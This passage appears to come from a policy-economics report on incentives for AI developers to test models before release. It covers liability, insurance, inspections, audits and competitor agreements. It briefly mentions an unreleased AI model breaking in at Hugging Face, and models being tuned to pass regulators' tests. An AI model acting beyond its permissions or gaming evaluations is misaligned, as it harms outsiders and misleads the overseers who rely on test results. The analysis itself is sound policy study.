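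Bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If those were worth $400 million, the start-up would have $600 million to lose, and the test would save it $12 million, enough to justify the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites work by Evans and Gilpatric showing that the wish to avoid bankruptcy can lead a firm to take more care if it fears being bankrupted by an accident, but less if it is more afraid of running out of money. AI start-ups that must grow quickly to keep their investors are probably more afraid of running out of money, and so take less care.

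Large developers are harder to bankrupt. In the paper, Cristian Trout examined whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout concluded that for the largest developers, lack of assets matters less than the race for market share. That conclusion depends on the size of the claim, because a company able to pay $100 billion would bear only a tenth of the damages from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

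Even a rich firm expects to pay less if victims can't trace the harm or if courts are slow. Suppose victims win only half of cases, because the harm is spread thinly or they can't show which model caused it, and payment comes five years later. If the firm discounts future costs by 15% a year, the delay halves the expected cost again, so the firm counts only a quarter of the damages. To make it behave as if its liability were 3, a court would have to award 12, twice the harm in the first example. Managers may discount the future even more heavily, since many will have changed jobs before the verdict.

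Firms can also use contracts to pass the risk to customers. JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This does little harm if the client understands the risk and demands a lower price for accepting it, because the seller can then earn more by making the agent safer. But most customers can't tell how carefully a firm has checked its product, so they won't ask for the right discount. Third parties can still sue, but under the contract a small deployer may be liable for damages it can't pay.

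### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than it reasonably should have, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The next table applies both rules to the earlier example of the $30 check, which cuts the average harm per output from $50 to $10. It assumes that the court considers the check reasonable and that every victim sues successfully.

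| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's average cost if it checks | $40 | $30 |
| Firm's average cost if it doesn't check | $50 | $50 |
| Harm left with victims if it checks | $0 | $10 |

The firm checks under both strict liability and negligence. But under negligence, victims bear the harm from errors that the check misses, so the firm doesn't count that harm when it decides how much output to sell or whether to look for a better check.

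To find a firm negligent, a court must also decide which tests a careful firm would have run, which is difficult when models and tests change every few months. A judge may look at what rivals do, but in a race to the bottom they all test too little. Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable, however. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

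Strict liability avoids this problem, but it can make firms too cautious when customers receive much of the benefit, for the reason behind Choi and colleagues' formula. Under a negligence rule, the court can account for that benefit when it decides how much testing was reasonable. Negligence can also work better on poor firms. In the example, a firm checks under strict liability only if it has at least $750 to lose per error. Under negligence, $600 is enough because checking frees the firm from all liability, provided that a firm that doesn't check must pay for every error.

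Trout favours strict liability for developers, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt outsiders, partly because it leaves a firm fewer arguments against paying. The case for any kind of liability is weaker for everyday faults that hurt customers, because firms lose sales when customers notice a product is unsafe.

Neither rule deals with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm or destroy the courts. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a fault in a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident first. If the court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra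 $100 million. This equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer takes that harm fully into account.

This only works if the developer can pay the $1 billion. It also depends on a court's estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the award is ten times too high. A developer could respond by preventing or hiding the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. American law is another obstacle, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 20 times as large.

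### What insurance can and cannot correct

Insurance can make a firm pay now for a loss that might come later. If the law required the start-up with $200 million to insure itself for $1 billion, a well-informed insurer would charge about $20 million to cover an untested release and almost nothing for a tested one. The start-up would then buy the $10 million test. It would not buy the insurance unless the law required it, because most of any payout would cover damages it could not have paid anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence from environmental accidents that firms with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

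An insured firm also has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by making the firm bear part of each loss, inspecting firms, charging riskier ones more, and refusing to cover firms that don't meet a standard. Insurance makes the public safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout sees no reason to expect insurers to systematically correct the effects of a first-mover advantage, because a fair premium equals the damages the firm would have paid on average. In the race with *k* at 0.9 and a liability of 2, each of two firms that rush together expects to pay 0.4 in damages. If each pays an insurer 0.4 instead, its average profit is the same, so both still rush. If the insurer can't tell who has tested and charges every firm the same premium, a firm can't lower its premium by waiting, so even a liability of 3, which would stop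 two uninsured firms from rushing, has no effect.

Insurers can still set a minimum standard. If every developer must have insurance and no insurer will cover an untested release, no developer can skip testing to release sooner. An insurer has little reason to make exceptions, since it doesn't care which of its customers gets ahead. But insurers compete too, and one that wants more business could accept weaker tests. Trout's paper describes insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, and others that encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality or hide information.

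Trout therefore proposes a single specialised insurer to cover a few large developers against catastrophes. Ideally, those developers would own it. They would have to buy its insurance rather than insure themselves through a subsidiary. The insurer could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone, much as American car insurers jointly fund a crash-testing institute. Such cooperation between insurers is rare, and an insurer owned by developers might be reluctant to set rules that slow them all down. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

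### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Most insurers have focused more on avoiding AI risks than on policing them. In 2025, according to Trout, brokers still expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured because policies exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

Exclusions have since spread to more ordinary losses. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage from a firm's products and completed work. Alana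 McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's work for clients, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims. But a blanket exclusion could be just as unclear now that AI is part of so much ordinary software. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

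An insurance exclusion for AI could lead a firm to check more, because the firm has to bear the loss itself, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, says that many firms have lost their AI cover without realising it and that most have not bought a separate AI policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She also says that standard cybersecurity measures would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. If so, insurers need new tests to tell careful firms from careless ones.

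A few specialists do require such tests. Armilla, which began selling AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and can cover losses if the model's performance declines. Trout's employer ties its insurance to audits of AI agents. These products reward checking more directly than an ordinary policy, but they remain a small part of the market.

### The law in December 2026

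The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software, including AI. It updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for their financial losses, as ActuIA explains. People can also claim for damaged property and lost private data.

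The directive deals with several weaknesses in liability. Firms can't use a contract to escape liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so having skipped a known test is no excuse. Member states can remove this defence. But the directive doesn't help a client who pays for a report full of invented references, because the loss is purely financial.

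A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over negligence. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act is enough.

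*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses a gap in liability rules for harm that AI models cause before release. The EU's product liability directive covers products on the market, so it probably would not cover a break-in by an unreleased model, like the one at Hugging Face. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

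In the United States, liability for AI comes mainly from state law and individual court decisions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, under product liability law over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided what a careful developer should have done.

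In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit over ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The journalist had not believed the claim, so the case is little guide to how a court would rule if an error caused serious harm.

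Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took enough care or that something else caused the harm.

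## Required tests and outside audits

Liability makes a firm pay only after its product has done harm. A government can instead require every firm to test before release and punish those that don't, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Why the rule has to cover every rival

In the two-firm race with a perfect test, when an early firm keeps 90% of the market, both firms release early if there is no testing rule. If a safe technology with the whole market earns $100 million per period, each firm then earns an average of $22.4 million. Requiring only firm A to test would cut its profit to $10.3 million, because firm B would still release early. Requiring both to test raises each firm's profit to $32.4 million, because neither loses customers while it tests.

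Each firm would still gain by breaking the rule and releasing early. Firm A earns $2.1 million more by doing so if B tests, and $12.1 million more if B cheats too. Under weak enforcement, cheating therefore encourages more cheating, because a firm that expects its rival to cheat has nearly six times as much to gain from doing the same.

### The inspection game

Suppose a firm saves *S* by skipping a required test, the regulator finds out with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. A firm that cares only about money complies if

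*p* × *F* ≥ *S*.

New York's new law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If skipping the test saves a firm $2 million, that fine alone can't deter it, even if the regulator is certain to find out. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a firm with a turnover of $10 billion. The next table shows how likely detection must be for fines of different sizes to deter a firm.

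| Fine | Detection needed if skipping saves $2 million | Detection needed if skipping saves $12.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $3 million | 67% | Cannot deter |
| $10 million | 20% | Cannot deter |
| $300 million | 0.7% | 4% |

Inspections cost money, so the regulator must also choose whether to inspect. Suppose the fine is $10 million and an inspection costs $0.5 million. If the firm has skipped the test, an inspection prevents $20 million of harm to the public. A firm caught skipping the test keeps the $2 million it saved but pays the fine. Each cell shows the firm's gain, then the public's gain excluding fine revenue.

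| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | $0, −$0.5 million | $0, $0 |
| Firm skips | −$8 million, −$0.5 million | $2 million, −$20 million |

If the firm always tested, inspections would waste money and the regulator would stop them, but then the firm would start skipping tests. In equilibrium, both sides act at random. The regulator inspects 20% of the time, which makes skipping and testing equally profitable for the firm. The firm skips tests 2.5% of the time, which makes an inspection just worth its cost. Doubling the fine would halve the number of inspections, but the firm would still skip 2.5% of the time, because that figure depends only on what the regulator gains and loses by inspecting.

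The regulator does better if it can commit to inspections in advance. If the law requires it to inspect 21% of releases, the firm always tests, and the average cost to the public falls from $0.5 million to about $0.1 million per release. A fixed annual audit is one such commitment.

A fine is seldom the only penalty, since the European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, and customers who hear of the violation may leave. If withdrawal would cost a firm $40 million in sales, a 5% chance of detection would outweigh the $2 million saved by skipping the test, even with a fine of only $1 million. In New York, the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A firm that skips the test on four releases in a row saves $8 million and could pay $10 million in fines, but it would still save money on average unless the chance of detection each time was above about 83%.

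Other omissions make the simple calculation too optimistic. The fines are maximums, and courts can reduce them for less serious violations. And if a regulator sometimes fines careful firms by mistake, firms have less reason to be careful, because the incentive depends on how much more likely a careless firm is to be fined than a careful one.

### What the laws require

Of the four main laws on the most capable models, only the EU's AI Act directly requires tests. Its *Article 55* requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. According to the Act's introductory text, developers should do this particularly before the model first goes on the market.

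The three US state laws rely mainly on disclosure: California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | What the developer must do | Who checks | When | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
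| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments by the time of release | The developer | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual audit | The developer and an outside auditor | Release reports from 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

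The state laws place their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can't avoid New York's law by moving to another state, because it covers any such model that operates even partly in New York. But smaller rivals can compete without a framework or an audit.

None of the three state laws names a test that a developer must run or a level of risk that would block a release. They cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths, so they don't apply to a report that a deployer did not check.

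Each developer writes its own framework, so it can lower its chance of a fine by promising less. The state can enforce a promise of 30 days of tests, but it can hardly enforce a promise of "appropriate" tests. OpenAI's framework includes a clause about matching a less careful rival, so using that clause would probably not break these laws. A developer must publish and justify any important change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise.

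A skipped test may also be hard to detect. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause injury, death or a catastrophe. A skipped test that does no harm would therefore go unreported. A California State Assembly analysis lists this harm requirement among the changes lawmakers made to SB 53. An employee might know about a skipped test, though, and the Illinois law protects safety staff who tell the authorities that their employer has violated that law.

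Lawmakers considered tougher rules. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts, according to an article on Mondaq.

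The EU's law does not cover models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. All three states partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But the state laws may not last in their present form. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

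### Why auditors may not look hard

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Each year, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and release reports. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that fails to get an audit faces the same fines as for other violations. If an audit cost $2 million, it would cost more than the fine for a first violation but less than the fine for a second.

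The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. If an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years, a critical report that loses the client would cost the auditor $2 million. The New York garages that passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby were under similar pressure.

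An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors misreport partly to please the firms that hire them, and that governments can reduce the pressure to do so. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An assessment of an AI developer is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading, so the same reforms might achieve less for AI audits.

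The way a government pays auditors can also backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but earns 1 unit less than a careless one, which catches none. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies can. If the risk is in a middle range, the companies develop safely only when they face a careful auditor.

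Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. They call these payments Vigilant Incentives. The more obvious policy, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch, would leave a careful auditor with no income, because it scares companies into behaving safely and then has nobody to catch. The table shows what each auditor earns in the middle range of risk, using Bova and colleagues' payment of 1.2 units.

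| Payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment for everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Payment for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government takes back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the last scheme makes careful auditing profitable. Even then, some auditors in the model stay careless. When companies have behaved safely for a while, auditors can become less careful without losing money, and unsafe companies return.

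Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that is equally good at detection. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is too low to justify it. Private auditors stop investing in detection then, because they can't deter the companies and would lose their payment. This advantage of private auditors matters less when AI can do a lot of harm to outsiders, since too little regulation is then a bigger worry than too much.

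The scheme depends heavily on the government finding the auditors' mistakes. In the table, it finds all of them. If it found only one in ten, a careless auditor would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units to make careful work worthwhile. Illinois has no such scheme. Its law fines developers but does not fine an auditor that misses a violation.

Later work suggests that customers could apply some of the pressure. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) adds users to a similar model and finds that, if regulation isn't too expensive, regulators do their job better when users trust AI only if regulation is effective. But most customers would struggle to judge a regulator. Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor and a developer may both want only to appear rigorous. In their numerical example, an audit strength of about 0.42 would eliminate all harm,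 however expensive it was to switch developers, but an audit for show would have a strength close to zero.

### What a rigorous audit would examine

A developer's published documents leave out much of what an auditor needs to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would assess the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would need access to the models' internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and staff. They would also choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company had selected.

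Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, so that auditors get more confidential information and depend less on the company's word. Nobody yet knows how to reach the third level, or the fourth, where an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

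The paper also suggests waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body could fill the government's role in Bova and colleagues' model. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more audits, but the checks they propose for auditors would apply to those organisations too.

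For now, developers largely decide how much access to give outside evaluators. Anthropic granted access in October 2026 and OpenAI in November, both with limits. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

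From 2028, the Illinois law will entitle auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers can still make auditors read these on site and restrict note-taking. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors.

### Approval before release

A stricter rule would make developers wait for permission before release, as drug companies do. None of the four laws requires this for a new general-purpose model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examine such rules for algorithms whose effects on outsiders are uncertain. They find that neither required approval nor required tests are enough for the best outcome. Combining required tests with liability comes close if the tests are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they do.

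An example with invented numbers shows why requiring a regulator's permission may not be enough. A developer can build a modest algorithm, which earns it 5 and does 1 unit of harm to outsiders, or an ambitious one, which earns it 12 and is equally likely to do 6 or 16 units of harm. A free test reveals how much harm the ambitious one would do. The regulator permits any release whose profit is greater than its expected harm, and the developer can pay at most 5 in damages.

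| Rule | Developer's average profit from the modest algorithm | Developer's average profit from the ambitious algorithm | Average gain to everyone from its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without a test | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Liability alone | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Test, then permission | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Test, then permission, with liability | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |

Requiring tests and permission before release blocks the worst releases. But without liability, the developer ignores the 6 units of harm that a permitted release causes, so it still prefers the ambitious algorithm. Adding liability makes the modest algorithm, which is also better for everyone, the more profitable choice.

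Requiring approval delays the benefits of a release. In the earlier race, an untested release had a 40% chance of being unsafe and did an average of 4 units of harm, while each period of delay deprived firms and users of 1.2 units of benefit. Waiting for a perfect test and a decision was therefore worthwhile if it took no more than three periods. If only 10% of releases were unsafe, the average harm would be 1 unit and each period of delay would lose 1.8 units of benefit, so even one period would be too long. This is a reason to require approval only for the riskiest models. Regulators may also take longer than they should, since the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a benefit that arrived late. And if they handle applications in order, firms may rush to apply first with half-finished tests.

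Any rule that depends on a test also gives developers a reason to train their models to pass that test. In the earlier example of a test that caught 75% of unsafe technologies, a technology that passed had a 14% chance of being unsafe. If developers learned to prepare for the test and it caught only 25% of unsafe technologies, more technologies would pass, and the chance that one of them was unsafe would rise to 33%. Developers can do this without intending to deceive anyone, by fixing only the faults the test detects. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test questions secret and replacing them often.

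## Agreements between competitors

Rival firms could also agree to test before release without a law requiring it. In Choi and colleagues' model, neither firm would have to pay the other to take part, because both gain equally when both test first. Whether the agreement lasts depends on which game describes their situation.

If a firm that deploys before its rival keeps 80% of the market, the firms are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to wait if the other does. Each then needs only good evidence that its rival will wait. If the early firm keeps 90%, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by deploying early even if its rival waits, so the agreement also needs a penalty or the prospect of future dealings.

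The firms could agree to penalize cheating themselves. Suppose a safe technology earns $100 million per period when it has the whole market. A firm then gains $2.1 million by rushing while its rival waits. To deter this, each firm could deposit $5 million with a third party and lose it if an inspector finds that it skipped the test. If the inspector catches half of all breaches, cheating costs $2.5 million on average, which is enough to deter it.

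Firms that make an agreement still ignore harm to outsiders. If their liability were 1 instead of 2, each would earn 0.424 when both release early and 0.324 when both wait, so they would have no reason to agree to wait.

### How soon a rival must notice a breach

AI developers usually compete to stay ahead from release to release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls this a perpetual race. A firm that cheats on one release can therefore lose its rival's cooperation on the next.

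Suppose an early firm keeps 90% of the market, and two firms agree to test every release. If either learns that the other has cheated, it stops waiting for good. Each firm earns 0.324 per release while both wait and 0.224 once both rush. A cheat earns 0.345 while its rival still waits. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to the next release relative to the present one. If the rival notices a breach before the next release, keeping the agreement pays when

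0.324 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 0.345 + *w* × 0.224 / (1 − *w*).

This is true if *w* is above about 0.17. If a firm can cheat on *m* releases before its rival reacts, the condition becomes

*w*ᵐ ≥ (0.345 − 0.324) / (0.345 − 0.224) ≈ 0.17.

The table shows what a firm earns over all releases if *w* is 0.5.

| Releases before the rival reacts (*m*) | Total from keeping the agreement | Total from cheating | Lowest *w* at which the agreement lasts |
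|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.569 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.56 |

At a weight of 0.5, cooperation survives a lag of two releases but fails at three. A model's release date is public, but outsiders may not know when the firm finished the model or how long it tested it. A firm that skipped its tests could claim they had gone quickly. The agreement can therefore last only if the firms can observe each other's testing.

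The weight also depends on whether a firm expects the competition to continue. If it would value the next release at 90% of this one, but sees a 50% chance that this release will end the competition, its weight falls to 0.45. A larger head start raises the lowest workable weight. With immediate detection, that minimum would rise from 0.17 to 0.43 if an early firm kept the whole market.

Permanently ending cooperation after a breach is harsh, because a false alarm would end it too. At a weight of 0.5, a milder response would also deter cheating. If both firms rushed one release after a breach and then went back to waiting, a firm that cheated would gain 0.021 and lose 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

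### What makes a commitment credible

One firm may be able to slow its rivals without an agreement. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too.

In the simple race from an earlier section, two firms each spend 20% of their budgets on speed. Suppose firm A commits to spending only 10%. Firm B can now win with less speed, so it cuts its share to about 15%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%. A's average gain rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and B's rises to 0.38.

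But once B has slowed down, A would earn more (0.27) by going back up to 18%. If B expects this, it won't slow down. A's promise is credible only if B can see what A spends and A would lose more than about 0.05 by breaking it.

A credible promise to wait doesn't always slow a rival. In Choi and colleagues' model of a race, firm A's commitment to wait makes firm B wait too if a firm that moves early keeps 80% of the market, but not if it keeps 90%.

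A published promise is easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as only a first step, to be followed by a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and then by a law. In the meantime, they want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If the figures were accurate, a rival could see whether the time spent on checks was shrinking. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to stop a release as "a claim, not a fact" without evidence that somebody has used or tested it, so they want that evidence too.

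California's law makes a promise enforceable if a developer writes it into its safety framework, but the maximum fine is less than the $2.1 million a firm gains by cheating in the example.

### The pledges of late 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Several pledges and proposals followed.

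| | What it says about checking | Who can observe it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | The auditors, company boards and the White House | Embarrassment, and perhaps a binding rule |
| Paris Call | Outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, if a company invites them | Embarrassment |
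| Anthropic's own steps | More work on security and alignment before the next big training run, and a 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | Anthropic's staff and the evaluators it lets in | Loss of trust among staff, customers and rivals |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Evidence of adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit | Anyone able to measure the model | None yet, because the companies have not agreed on limits |

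President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, on September 29 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House is considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). That possibility gives the companies a reason to comply.

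Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until December 31 to choose an external auditor. It will be easy to tell whether a company has met that deadline, but harder to judge the quality of the audit. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

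The Paris Call of November 9 is vaguer, with no deadlines or common risk limits, so a company could put off outside tests for years without clearly breaking its word. The incident alerts may be more useful, because they could reveal a rival's poor testing sooner. Ten companies signed the call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

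Anthropic's steps involve the largest sacrifice of the four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

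These costs make it more believable that Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't oblige it to accept similar costs next time. The company describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and can end it. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could probably tell whether it keeps to the wait, but they can't enforce it.

The delay may also have little effect on the race as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped training. But the estimate comes from a forecasting model and leaves out how much safer the extra work may make Anthropic's next AI model.

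Amodei expects such steps to influence rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become more interested in those practices. If he is right, a careful firm gains staff, which partly offsets what it loses by being slow. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and recruits can respond only to practices they know about.

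OpenAI published its proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the actual next word a 1 in 10 chance on average, its perplexity is roughly 10.

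Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A firm could then stay within the limit while quickly making its models more capable, and its rivals might not notice for several releases.

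### Whether joint delay is collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm can delay its own product, but rivals that agree to delay theirs may be breaking the law. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

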